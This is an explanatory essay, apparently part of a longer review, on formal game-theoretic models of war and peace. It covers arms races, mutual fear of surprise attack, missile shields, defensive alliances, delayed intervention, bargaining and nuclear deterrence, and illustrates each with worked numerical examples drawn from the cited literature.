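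Choice matters partly because weapons cost money in peacetime. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that arm to deter one another, and the expense makes each of them value the status quo less. This creates a feedback loop, since a state that gets less from peace has less reason to keep it. In the three-level example, V stays at 10 while F, W and S change. With few weapons, peace passes the test by only 0.5. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each side spends 5 per cent of its peacetime income on weapons, V falls from 10 to 9.5 and the margin disappears, assuming that the war payoffs stay the same. At the level of extreme destruction, the margin is too wide for any plausible expense to remove.

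Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, let two states choose how many arms to acquire and then whether to attack. They vary the advantage of attackers over defenders and find that states are worst off when it is intermediate. If defence is much easier, a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. If attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be short and small. In between, states need expensive arsenals to deter each other. This resembles the pattern in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, but it concerns the states' welfare rather than whether peace can last, and the advantage of attack rather than the number of weapons. (*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also finds a non-monotonic relationship, between the cost of conflict and its probability, but explains it by a switch from strategic complements to substitutes.)

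Abbink and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which players chose whether to arm. Pairs of players earned money over 12 rounds, and each player could spend one Australian dollar per round on a "rocket". A player with more rockets than the other could pay a further A$1.50 to strike, which wiped out the victim's past earnings and nine-tenths of their future earnings and left them unable to strike back. If the two players had the same number of rockets, a strike by either ruined both. Rockets earned nothing and strikes brought no direct gain, so players who cared only about money, and knew that the other did too, would have bought no rockets and never attacked.

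Many players armed, and some struck. When players couldn't see how many rockets their opponent had, they struck much less often but did not buy significantly fewer rockets. Abbink and colleagues suggest that a player might strike to stop paying for an arms race with an opponent who keeps trying to catch up. This motive, which is closer to prevention than to preemption, cannot arise when weapon stocks are fixed. An arms race could therefore lead to war even if peace could have held with stocks fixed at any level reached along the way.

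### Guns and nuclear weapons

Chassang and Padro i Miquel developed their argument to reconcile two widely held views. One is that nuclear weapons helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly. The other is that the spread of semi-automatic weapons fuels civil wars in Africa. Both views can be right if guns belong on the steep part of the damage curve and nuclear weapons near its ceiling.

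The comparison of rifles and hydrogen bombs illustrates the model but does not test it. The paper has no data on either weapon and does not estimate where either lies on the curve. It also puts both on a single scale while holding ρF and ρS fixed, although the advantage of surprise could be quite different in a village raid and a nuclear exchange.

Both theories predict that very destructive weapons will keep the peace, so the nuclear case would not distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for guns. When two groups both acquire more guns, they should be less likely to fight under common knowledge, but may be more likely to fight under strategic risk. A good test would follow pairs of rival groups that armed at about the same rate.

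The available studies of civil war mostly examine governments that import weapons, which is a different question. Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues, in *The build-up of coercive capacities*, studied 137 countries from 1949 to 2013. A government may buy arms because it expects a rebellion, so a correlation alone would not show that the arms caused the war. They therefore estimated the effects in both directions together, and also used imports of weapons unsuited to civil war to isolate the effect of those suited to it. They found that arms imports did not cause civil wars in general but made them significantly more likely in countries already at high risk.

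Research on Africa also links arms imports to civil conflict. Gallea (2023), in *Weapons and war*, used historical links between buyers and sellers, together with changes in the sellers' own involvement in conflicts, and found that arms imports made internal conflict more likely. Balestra and Caruso (2026), in *Arms Import and Civil Conflict Onset*, studied 46 sub-Saharan countries from 1960 to 2022 and found that conflicts following at least three years of peace were more likely to begin after unusually large arms deliveries. Future deliveries did not predict these conflicts, which makes it less likely that governments were simply buying weapons for wars they expected. Several older studies, however, had found no link between arms imports and the outbreak of civil war.

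These findings count against the idea that weapons always deter, but they do not show that strategic risk is the reason. When only one side arms, its payoff from attacking rises, so war can become more likely even under common knowledge. Pamp and colleagues and Balestra and Caruso both measured deliveries of major conventional weapons, such as aircraft and artillery, rather than small arms. Pamp and colleagues left out small arms because the records are shorter and less consistent, and they saw no reason to assume both kinds of weapon have the same effect. They also left out transfers to rebels, which are mostly secret.

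Pamp and colleagues note another explanation, that rebels who see a government arming may attack preventively, before it becomes stronger. Magesan and Swee (2023) found that purchases of American weapons made civil war more likely but political repression less likely. They conclude that military investment leads to civil war in countries where the government would otherwise have used repression to keep an aggrieved opposition down. The earlier peace in such countries depended on coercion, not on both sides preferring to leave each other alone.

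The evidence on nuclear weapons is also less clear than the consensus that Chassang and Padro i Miquel describe. According to an earlier estimate, pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely than other pairs to fight wars. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* used different statistical methods and found no significant difference. With so few nuclear states and so few wars, this result does not rule out a deterrent effect, but it shows how much the earlier estimate depended on method. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, describe the research as mixed and argue that it has overlooked indirect conflicts, which they find are significantly more likely between nuclear states. A model in which states can choose only peace or attack cannot represent these conflicts.

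The working paper's wording about nuclear weapons varies. Its introduction describes very destructive weapons as "typically" deterrent, but a later passage describes them as "always" deterrent, which is too strong if a first strike can disarm the victim. In the abstract of the 2010 article, Chassang and Padro i Miquel keep the more cautious claim that larger weapons stocks "can have" a non-monotonic effect under strategic risk. They also keep the result that weapons unambiguously help peace under common knowledge, but qualify it with "in our model". The abstract mentions neither guns nor nuclear weapons.

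## Do unequal strength, shields, alliances or intervention make peace safer?

An equal build-up changes both sides' payoffs in the same way, but most security policies favour one side or bring in outsiders. A government may arm while its rival does not, build a missile shield, join an alliance or count on foreign troops to stop a war. Under common knowledge, these policies affect peace only by changing the predatory incentive, F − V. Under strategic risk, the preemptive incentive, W − S, matters too, and a single policy can raise one incentive while lowering the other.

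| Policy | Predatory incentive | Preemptive incentive |
|---|---|---|
| One side becomes far stronger | Rises for the stronger side, falls for the weaker | Falls for both in the end |
| One side builds a shield | Rises for the owner, falls for its opponent | Falls for the owner if the shield helps most against surprise |
| One side gains an ally that helps only victims | Falls for the opponent | Falls for the member |
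| Outsiders stop any war after a delay | Rises for both | Falls for both if the victim would otherwise stay worse off |

### Can unequal strength keep the peace?

Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that, under common knowledge, unequal strength always makes peace harder to keep. A side that arms alone gains more from a surprise attack, and peace depends on the side that is more tempted to attack.

Strategic risk can reverse this. Peace then requires the product of the two sides' values of V − F to exceed the product of their values of W − S. Suppose V is 10 for both sides.

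| | V − F for each side | Product | W − S for each side | Product | Can peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 3 and 3 | 9 | 4 and 4 | 16 | No |
| Unequal strength | 1.5 and 6 | 9 | 3 and 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

The stronger side would now lose only 1.5 by attacking a peaceful neighbour, but the weaker side would lose 6, so the first product is still 9. The second product falls sharply. The stronger side can expect to win most of the prize even if it is attacked first. The weaker side will lose badly whether or not it strikes at the same moment, so it has almost no reason to preempt, and its opponent knows this. The value that peace must exceed falls from 11 to about 8.8 under strategic risk, but rises from 7 to 8.5 under common knowledge.

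Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that peace can be impossible between equals but possible when one side is overwhelmingly strong. They do not cover the cases in between, but we can work them out from their benchmark model. The next table uses the same smooth damage curve, prize of 8 and effects of surprise as the last section. Each entry is the smallest value of peace that passes the test.

| Stronger side's stock | Weaker side has 5 weapons, common knowledge | Weaker side has 5 weapons, strategic risk | Weaker side has 1 weapon, strategic risk |
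|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the weaker side's | 5.2 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 times as large | 5.9 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| 5 times as large | 6.4 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 times as large | 6.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Unlimited | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Each step towards inequality helps when the weaker side has five weapons, but a moderate imbalance does harm when it has only one. A peace worth 10 could last at one weapon each or at one against ten, but not at one against five. An opponent with five weapons can do damage of 10 in a surprise attack but only 4 in a simultaneous war, which gives the weaker side a strong reason to preempt. Against ten weapons it has almost as much reason to preempt, but it would lose far more by attacking an opponent that had not planned to attack. A state that sets out to become overwhelmingly strong may therefore have to pass through a dangerous stage.

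The weaker side must also keep enough weapons to hurt the stronger one. As the stronger side's stock grows without limit, the weaker side's preemptive incentive disappears, and the condition for peace becomes

V > m − D(ρS k),

where m is the prize, k is the weaker side's stock and ρS k is what remains effective after a surprise attack. Fear has dropped out, and only the damage that the weaker side can still do restrains the stronger side's greed. A peace worth 7.5 would survive next to an overwhelmingly strong neighbour if the weaker side had 5 weapons, but not if it had 1.

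Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that "restrained superiority" may be best for peace and that attempts to level the playing field may be misguided. Kydd (2022) reaches a related conclusion in *Penalizing Atrocities* about wars already under way, such as Syria's. In his model, outsiders who try to create a balance of power prolong the war and lead the government to commit more atrocities. He contrasts this approach with directly penalizing the killing of civilians.

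Peace between unequal sides can still be a poor deal for the weaker one. In the example with V = 10, the stronger side could take half of what the weaker side gets from peace, and peace would still pass the test.

### Why might a shield be dangerous?

In 2002, President George W. Bush began to deploy a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which meant abandoning a 1972 treaty that restricted such defences. The United States argued that a shield only reduces the damage from an incoming strike and so threatens nobody. Russia and China called the plan destabilizing. In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that each side identified one effect of a shield, which protects the victim of a surprise attack but also protects an aggressor from retaliation.

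They give a shield to one of two otherwise identical countries. Let f, w and s be the payoffs in a single period from striking first, from open war and from suffering a surprise attack. Open war follows any attack and never ends. The shield raises its owner's payoff by μs in the period when the owner suffers a surprise attack and by μw in every period of open war. It also lowers the opponent's payoff from striking first by μf.

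Under common knowledge, such a shield always makes peace harder to keep. It doesn't increase the owner's immediate gain from attacking, but it makes the war that follows less painful, so the owner's F rises by δμw/(1 − δ). Under strategic risk, the shield makes peace easier to keep if

μs > μw/(1 − δ) − μf + [δ/(1 − δ)] × μw μf/(w − s).

To make peace safer, the shield must help the victim of a surprise attack much more than it helps a country already at war. In the earlier example, where w is 0.4 and s is −3.6, suppose that the shield adds 0.1 in each period of open war and takes 0.5 from a surprise attacker. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shield makes peace safer only if μs is above 0.61. The value that peace must exceed falls from 11 to 10.8 if μs is 1, but rises to 11.2 if μs is only 0.2.

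The required help grows quickly as the two countries become more patient.

| Discount factor, δ | μs must be above |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 10.74 |

Patience matters because the shield's two effects last for different lengths of time. The shield reduces its owner's preemptive incentive by μs − μw, but only through the first period of the war, because in later periods it is worth the same however the war began. But it protects an aggressor throughout the war, and a patient country gives those later periods more weight.

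Chassang and Padró i Miquel allow that a shield could still help patient countries if it were disproportionately useful against surprise attacks, but their own assumptions limit this possibility. In the example, a μs above 4.1 would make being attacked by surprise better than fighting from the start, which contradicts the first-strike advantage. No such shield can therefore help once the discount factor is above about 0.976.

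### What if the war cannot go on for ever?

*Defensive Weapons and Star Wars* (Giacomello and Lambertini, 2016) uses a short, severe punishment because endless war is hard to imagine after a nuclear attack. After any attack, both countries must strike each other with a prescribed intensity for one period and then return to peace. If either deviates, the punishment starts again.

In their model, a strike is worth z times as much to the attacker as an equal strike costs its victim. When neither country has a shield, peace can last if δ is at least z/4. The same is true when both have equally good shields, because these reduce the gain from attacking and the pain of punishment in the same proportion. If the shields stop different fractions of an attack, α₁ and α₂, the first country needs

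δ₁ ≥ (z/4) × [(1 − α₂)/(1 − α₁)]².

With z = 1, both countries need a discount factor of at least 0.25 without shields. If one of them builds a shield that stops 30 per cent of an attack, its own requirement rises to 0.51 and its opponent's falls to 0.12. If the shield stops half of an attack, the owner will strike however patient it is. A threat of endless war gives the same pattern, but every requirement is twice as high. (The article prints the formula for this case with a 4 in the denominator where its payoffs imply a 2.)

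Equal shields may make peace harder to keep if both countries would otherwise destroy each other within a few periods. Giacomello and Lambertini point out that shields could keep both countries alive longer after the first strike. An attacker would then expect a higher payoff from striking.

Their model supports half of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument, that under common knowledge a one-sided shield tempts its owner to attack. It can't test the other half, because neither country has private information, so neither has to fear a surprise. A return to peace after one period of nuclear war is hardly more realistic than an endless war. Giacomello and Lambertini acknowledge that the wider literature is divided. Work in perfect deterrence theory finds that a one-sided shield strengthens deterrence, although it may leave the rival dissatisfied with the status quo.

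### An ally that helps only the victim

A shield works no matter who started the war, but an ally can make its help depend on who attacked first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel consider a third country that promises to fight for a member only if the member suffers a surprise attack. In each later period of the war, the ally's help raises the victim's payoff by η and lowers the aggressor's by η. The ally stays out if the member attacks first or if both sides attack together.

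Under common knowledge, one side's membership changes nothing. The opponent is less tempted to attack the member, but the member is as tempted as before, and peace depends on the side that is more tempted to attack. But under strategic risk, membership always helps, because it raises the member's S and lowers the opponent's F without changing any other payoff.

In the example with V = 10, δ = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the ally's help raises the victim's payoff by 1.8 in total and lowers the attacker's by 1.8. Each pair below lists the member first.

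| | V − F | Product | W − S | Product | Can peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ally | 3 and 3 | 9 | 4 and 4 | 16 | No |
| Ally helps only against a surprise attack | 3 and 4.8 | 14.4 | 2.2 and 4 | 8.8 | Yes |
| Ally helps in any war | 1.2 and 4.8 | 5.8 | 4 and 4 | 16 | No |

Patience strengthens this kind of alliance, because the help continues for as long as the war does and an aggressor never benefits from it.

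In the last row, the ally can't tell who struck first, so it supports the member in every war. The member gets the same help whether it attacks or waits, so waiting is no safer than attacking, and it now has more to gain from starting a war. The value that peace must exceed rises from 11 to 11.4, so the alliance makes peace harder to sustain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel write that such an alliance is no different from a defensive weapon.

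The ally doesn't always have to know who attacked first, though. Suppose it always helps when the member suffers a surprise attack, but sometimes also helps by mistake when the member attacked first or both sides attacked together. In the example, peace can last as long as the ally makes this mistake in fewer than about 35 per cent of such wars. Satellites and seismographs may provide good enough evidence after a missile launch or an invasion. Identifying the attacker is harder when a war grows out of border skirmishes, or when an attack comes through computer networks and the attacker can disguise its origin.

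The promise also has to be believable. In the model, the ally is simply certain to come. If both sides thought it only half likely to do so, its help would be worth 0.9 instead of 1.8, and the peace in the example would fail again. (It needs help worth more than 1.)

Chassang and Padró i Miquel give NATO as an example of a defensive alliance, but they say the difficulty of establishing who started a war could be a problem with its expansion. They say the same difficulty has been an important concern in relations between the United States and Taiwan, which had a mutual defence treaty from 1955. The Taiwan Relations Act, which replaced the treaty in 1979, deliberately contains no collective defence clause.

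### Can a late rescue still help?

Outsiders may also intervene without taking sides, by stopping the war and imposing a settlement. If they could do this the moment anyone attacked, attacking would gain nothing, and peace would last whenever it was better than the settlement. Peacekeepers usually arrive later. Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that they stop the war after T periods, and that each side then receives π′ per period, no more than it would have had from peace.

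Under common knowledge, a delayed intervention always makes peace harder to keep, because it shortens the war, and the prospect of a long war deters surprise attacks. A longer delay is better for peace, and a firm commitment never to intervene is best.

Under strategic risk, a rescue also limits what the victim of a surprise attack can lose. Let f_T, w_T and s_T be the payoffs in period T of the war to a side that struck first, to one that attacked at the same time as its opponent, and to one that suffered a surprise attack. Stopping the war just before that period, rather than just after it, makes peace easier to keep if

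f_T + w_T − s_T > π′.

The intervention gives an aggressor π′ instead of f_T, which makes attacking out of greed more attractive. It also removes w_T − s_T, the continuing advantage of not having been caught off guard, which weakens the motive to attack out of fear.

Whether a rescue helps therefore depends on what happens to the victim as the war goes on. The two conflicts compared here both have a δ of 0.9, a simultaneous war that yields 0.4 per period and a settlement that yields 0.8. In the first, the attacker gets 1.2 at first and 0.7 in each later period, while the victim falls further behind, getting 0 at first and −0.6 in each later period. In the second, which is the earlier example, the attacker gets 3.4 and the victim −3.6 at first, but the victim recovers and both get 0.4 in each later period. The entries show how valuable peace must be to last.

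| Outsiders stop the war | Victim falls behind, common knowledge | Victim falls behind, strategic risk | Victim recovers, common knowledge | Victim recovers, strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 period | 8.4 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 14.6 |
| After 2 periods | 8.3 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| After 3 periods | 8.2 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Never | 7.5 | 16.9 | 7.0 | 11.0 |

In the first conflict, a peace worth 10 would last under strategic risk if outsiders promised a rescue within two periods. Without that promise, peace would have to be worth almost 17. In the second conflict, a peace worth 12 would last if outsiders stayed away but fail if they promised to come late. The victim would suffer nearly all its losses before this late help arrived, so the rescue would do little to reduce its fears and would spare the aggressor most of the punishment.

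If a victim recovers more slowly, intervening early can help, but intervening late can do harm. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that intervention best suits conflicts in which the first strike leaves a lasting disadvantage. They don't say which actual wars fit this description, and an outsider would have to judge that before the fighting began, because that is when a promise to intervene has its effect.

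### Does the promise of rescue encourage rebellion?

The main objection to promising intervention is moral hazard, an idea from the study of insurance. Protection against a loss can make people more willing to risk it. A driver with theft insurance may park on a less secure street, or even arrange for someone to steal the car. Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, applies the idea to groups that might suffer genocide or ethnic cleansing. He argues that states usually commit such violence in retaliation for a rebellion, and that the hope of foreign help makes rebellion more attractive. Some rebels take a risk they would otherwise avoid, while others provoke attacks on their own people to bring in foreign forces. Since help tends to come too late or be too small, many civilians die who might have lived if nobody had expected it.

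Kuperman's evidence comes mainly from Bosnia and Kosovo, where he interviewed most of the senior leaders on the rebel side. In *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, he reports that Bosnia's Muslim leaders declared independence in 1992 knowing that they could not defend it themselves. Omer Behmen, one of the most influential of them, said the aim was to hold out long enough to bring in the international community. In Kosovo, the rebel leader Hashim Thaci acknowledged that his movement knew its attacks would bring ruthless retaliation against civilians.

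These interviews are good evidence of what the leaders expected, but weaker evidence that the wars would not have happened if the leaders had had no hope of foreign help. Leaders who won foreign support also had reasons to say afterwards that they had planned to get it.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result does not cover rebels like these, because their settlement treats both sides alike and is never better than peace. Suppose that in the first conflict above, outsiders stop the war after one period, but the settlement gives one group 1.2 per period, perhaps because it gains independence. Attacking a peaceful opponent is then worth 12 to that group, compared with 10 for peace, so it attacks even under common knowledge. Even suffering a surprise attack is worth 10.8, so the group would gain by provoking one, as in Kuperman's cases of deliberate provocation. The two arguments are therefore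 compatible. A promise to stop the fighting can calm both sides' fears, but it creates a predatory incentive if it is likely to reward one of them.

Outsiders could act like a defensive alliance and protect a group only if it had not started the fighting. But humanitarian intervention is meant to protect civilians, who may have had no say in the rebellion, so abandoning them because of what the rebels did would defeat its purpose.

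Other writers doubt that the insurance analogy fits. An insurer often cannot see how careful its customers are, but a rebellion is public, and outsiders can in principle refuse to support it. Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, argues that the theory must be redefined before it can describe intervention properly. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) adds that failing to intervene can also cause war, by leaving an aggressor undeterred. The best policy therefore varies by case, and may be to intervene at random, since knowing for certain whether outsiders will intervene can encourage one side or the other to attack.

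Formal models also give conditional answers. In *The Road to Hell?*, Kydd and Straus (2013) weigh how far intervention deters atrocities against how far it encourages rebellion. According to Auger, Chang and Sanders (2017), they find that intervention can reduce the human toll of conflict if the outsider is strong and neutral enough. In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, the two sides also choose how heavily to arm and whether to negotiate. In that model, interventions that make war less destructive for everyone raise the probability of conflict. This resembles the common-knowledge result, in which a milder war deters less.

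All of this assumes that intervention shortens the war. *Lessons from Libya*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that NATO's 2011 campaign made the Libyan war about six times as long, because the alliance set out to overthrow the government rather than mainly to protect civilians. That estimate depends on how the war would have gone without NATO, but an intervention that prolongs the fighting would not reassure a frightened side the way intervention does in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model.

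Kuperman wants to reform intervention rather than end it. He accepts that it has saved thousands of lives and may have deterred other atrocities. He also notes that some governments respond to the threat of intervention by holding back, while others step up the violence to crush a rebellion before help can arrive. Limiting intervention to discourage rebels could also make governments readier to use force against them.

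## What changes when the sides can bargain, back down or answer later?

The fear models give each side two options, peace or attack, and usually make both sides choose at the same time, with no chance to settle their dispute. Real rivals can also divide what they are disputing, back down when challenged, or wait and respond to the other side's move. These options can prevent some of the wars the fear models predict, but they also create other ways for war to start.

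### Why not strike a bargain?

War is destructive, so there is usually some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states might still fail to agree on one. One of his answers is that when striking first is an advantage, neither side can credibly promise not to attack, which he calls a commitment problem. He imagines two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Repeated encounters don't make their promises credible, because the victim may not survive the first one.

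Suppose two states are dividing a territory worth 100. A war would cost each state 10, and each would have an even chance of winning the whole territory. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both would rather accept any division that gives the first state between 40 and 60 than fight. These divisions make up the bargaining range.

Now suppose that striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. Either state can now get 44 by attacking, so the range shrinks to between 44 and 56. In Fearon's general formula, it runs from

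p_f − c_A to p_s + c_B,

where p_f is the first state's chance of winning if it strikes first, p_s is its chance if the other state does, and c_A and c_B are the two states' costs of war. If the advantage is more than 10 points, the range is empty. With an advantage of 15 points, for example, each state could get 55 by striking first, and no division gives both of them that much. Both would still prefer an equal split to war, but neither could trust the other to respect it.

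In this model, a first-strike advantage causes war through the predatory incentive. Fearon's condition does not depend on what a state would lose by waiting while its opponent attacks, but that loss matters if the states also face strategic risk. With an advantage of 7 points, an equal split is inside the range, because a surprise attack is worth only 47. Yet a state would lose 7 by staying peaceful against an attack and only 3 by attacking a peaceful opponent, so a 30 per cent suspicion that its opponent will attack is enough to make it strike. The next table adds the earlier test for unequal sides, which compares the products of the two states' losses.

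| First-strike advantage | First state's share under common knowledge | First state's share under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 4 points | 44 to 56 | 45.5 to 54.5 |
| 7 points | 47 to 53 | No division works |
| 15 points | No division works | No division works |

Here, strategic risk halves the advantage that a peaceful bargain can survive, from 10 points to 5.

"Offensive advantage" can also mean other things. If it means only that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, Fearon finds that the bargaining range narrows but the commitment problem does not arise. If it means that new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, the range can widen, because states that care most about survival have more to fear from any war.

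Fearon thought that first-strike advantages rarely cause wars on their own, and more often make other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome by leaving fewer acceptable deals. He also doubted that two states would fail to coordinate in a stag hunt, since they could talk. That objection is reasonable if both know the payoffs, but his own bargaining model shows why talk can fail when they don't. A state asked how willing it is to fight will give whatever answer leads to the smallest demand, so its answer reveals nothing. Aumann objected to promises of peace on similar grounds.

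### Can war start without fear of attack?

Bargaining can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the disputed territory yields 1 per period and both states have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole territory is worth 10. A declining state has an even chance of winning a war now, at a cost of 1, so war is worth 4 to it. From the next period on, its rival would have a 70 per cent chance of winning and could therefore demand 80 per cent of the territory, leaving the declining state 0.2 per period. Even if the rival gives up the whole territory for the current period, peace is worth only 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to the declining state, so it fights.

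It would accept peace if its rival's chance were to rise no higher than about 57 per cent. Fearon stresses that the declining state in this preventive war fears the peace it will later have to accept, rather than an attack. Both states understand each other's motives perfectly, but the rising one cannot commit to making only modest demands later. Powell (2006) treats first-strike advantages and preventive war as versions of the same problem, in which large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

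A temporary fall in income can also start a war. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, begin with evidence that civil wars are more common in poor countries and that they occur when incomes fall. A common explanation is that people with low incomes give up little by fighting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that this can explain why wars occur when incomes fall, but not why they are more common in poor countries.

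Poverty and a temporary fall in income can affect the decision to attack differently. If attacking would cost a group a year's income of 100 and bring future gains worth 80, it does not pay. In a country ten times poorer, it would cost 10 and bring gains of 8, so it still does not pay. But if a drought in the first country halves this year's income and leaves the future value of the land unchanged, the cost falls to 50 and the group attacks.

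This explanation does not need private information. When Chassang and Padró i Miquel add private, imperfect information about the state of the economy, mutual fear worsens the effect of a bad year. A war that follows a drought is therefore weak evidence of fear, since the drought alone might have caused it.

Private information can cause war even without a first-strike advantage. Baliga and Sjöström explain in *Causes of War* (2024) that if both sides know their relative strength, dividing what they dispute in proportion to that strength is better for both than war, however little they mind fighting. If strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will insist on a large share, and a weak side would pretend to be strong unless doing so carried some risk of war.

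### Why might a costlier war invite more challenges?

In a stag hunt, the victim of a surprise attack cannot give way, but it can in the game that Baliga and Sjöström analyze in *The strategy and technology of conflict*. Each side holds part of a disputed territory and may challenge the other by moving troops in to claim more. If only one side does so, the other can concede or fight. If both do, neither can back down and they go to war. Each side knows its own cost of making a challenge, which might depend on sanctions or popularity at home, but not its opponent's.

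The best challenge is the largest demand that the opponent would accept. If war would be more damaging, the opponent is readier to concede, so a challenger can demand more. Both sides therefore become more likely to make challenges, and war breaks out more often. But once a side would rather give up everything than fight, making war even more damaging cannot extract more from it. It only makes a clash worse, so challenges become rarer.

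To see the size of the effect, suppose that each side starts with half the territory. A side's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of its share, and equals 100 if it holds the whole territory. Challenging alone raises a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if its opponent fights. Making a challenge also reduces a side's satisfaction by an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

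| Cost of war to each side | Share the conceding side keeps | Chance that a given side challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 20% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 4% | 23% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 0% | 25% | 6.0% |
| 80 | 0% | 18% | 3.4% |

Baliga and Sjöström link this pattern to the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that weapons too terrible to use can encourage smaller provocations. They suggest that Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960 because he was convinced the United States would back down rather than risk a major war.

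The actions in this example are strategic substitutes, so a side is most tempted to challenge when it expects its opponent to stay quiet. In the model, actions are complements only if the cost of war is fairly low and the first mover has a large military advantage. For them to be complements in this example, the cost of war would have to be below about 21. At a cost of 5, the first mover's advantage would also have to be above about 28 percentage points.

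A larger advantage makes it worse to be caught out by a challenge, but also makes challenging more rewarding. The first effect is stronger when each additional piece of land matters less to a side than the one before, because losing land then hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. If the sides would rather gamble for the whole territory than divide it, perhaps because of national prestige, the actions are always substitutes.

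These results depend on the sides being able to concede. Baliga and Sjöström also describe a fear game in which any attack starts a war. There, the preemptive incentive depends on the first-strike advantage, while a higher cost of war reduces the predatory incentive, so the actions are complements no matter how costly war is.

More destructive weapons can therefore endanger peace by rewarding greed, as well as by increasing fear under strategic risk. A shield that reduces the damage its owner would suffer in a war can help against greed. If the owner would fight rather than concede everything, a better shield makes the owner concede less, and the opponent becomes less likely to challenge. But if the owner would concede everything rather than fight, and the actions are complements, a better shield makes the owner more aggressive, and the opponent challenges more often out of fear.

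### Would a frightened side rather yield than strike?

A side that expects an attack may prefer to back down rather than strike first. According to Fearon, Robert Powell argued in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) that, contrary to Schelling's suggestion, reciprocal fear of surprise attack would not draw rational adversaries into war.

With the original payoffs of 10 for peace, 7 for a surprise attack, 4 for mutual attack and 0 for the victim, the option to yield could prevent attacks made out of fear. Suppose that one side can end the crisis at any time by making a concession that leaves it with 8. It will never strike first, because even a successful surprise attack is worth only 7. Its opponent knows this and so has no attack to fear. The opponent also prefers peace, worth 10, to a surprise attack, worth 7, so neither side strikes, even if yielding would be too damaging for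 the opponent to consider.

This argument would fail if yielding were worth only 5 to both sides, because each would then prefer a successful surprise attack to yielding. It would also fail if yielding came too late to stop an attack or if the opponent would attack anyway. Yielding is therefore most likely to prevent preemption when retaliation would make even a successful first strike disastrous.

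The option to yield can make deterrence harder, though. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, studies a conventional war that might become nuclear by accident. A defender first chooses the size of its army. A challenger then decides whether to try to seize something of value, and if it does, the defender fights or gives way. To deter the challenger, the defender's chance of winning a conventional war must be at least as large as both

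αv_C/(c_C + nN_C) and 1 − αv_D/(c_D + nN_D).

Here v is the value of the prize, c is the cost of fighting per unit of time, and N is the loss from a nuclear exchange. C and D mark the challenger and the defender. The rate of nuclear accidents is n, and α is larger if conventional wars end sooner. The first condition makes war unattractive to the challenger, and the second makes the defender willing to fight. Nuclear risk makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

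Suppose α is 0.1 and, for both sides, c is 2 and N is 100. The table gives the chance of winning that the defender needs.

| Value of the prize to both sides | No nuclear risk | Nuclear accident rate of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 55% |
| 8 | 60% | 64% |

When the prize is worth 12, nuclear risk can substitute for part of the defender's army. When it is worth 8, the defender needs a stronger army, because without one it would rather give up the prize. Schram uses this result to explain why nuclear weapons could not simply replace conventional forces during the Cold War.

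In Schram's model, states can also have a reason to act forcefully even when they don't fear a surprise attack. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for an accident. With the numbers above, the chance that a war turns nuclear is about 0.5 per cent if each side is equally likely to win, but below 0.2 per cent if one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A government may therefore use overwhelming force to end a conflict quickly, as Schram thinks the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. However, only the defender can choose its forces in the model, and Schram acknowledges that some results can fail if the challenger can arm too.

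### What if the victim can answer later?

An attack or a build-up is less tempting if the other side will respond in kind. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, repeats Baliga and Sjöström's arms game indefinitely. Each side's private cost of arming stays fixed, and each can see what its opponent has done. In the equilibrium he studies, both hold back until one of them arms. From then on, each side arms unless it is a pacifist, meaning it would rather fall behind than pay for weapons.

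In the earlier example, with costs from 0 to 100, a gain of 5 and a harm of 90, fear leads 33.3 per cent of types to arm in a single encounter. In the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9, only about 1 per cent arm in the first period. Even most of the true aggressors, who make up 5 per cent of types, hold back because arming would probably provoke a lasting arms race.

Pacifists have opposite effects in the two games.

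| Harm from falling behind | Pacifists | Arm in a single encounter | Arm in the first period of the repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 33.3% | 1.0% |
| 80 | 20% | 20.0% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 9.1% | 3.0% |

In a single encounter, pacifists calm their opponents' fears. In the repeated game, they make arming more attractive because they will not retaliate. (The harm falls as the number of pacifists rises because a pacifist is defined as a side whose cost of arming exceeds the harm.)

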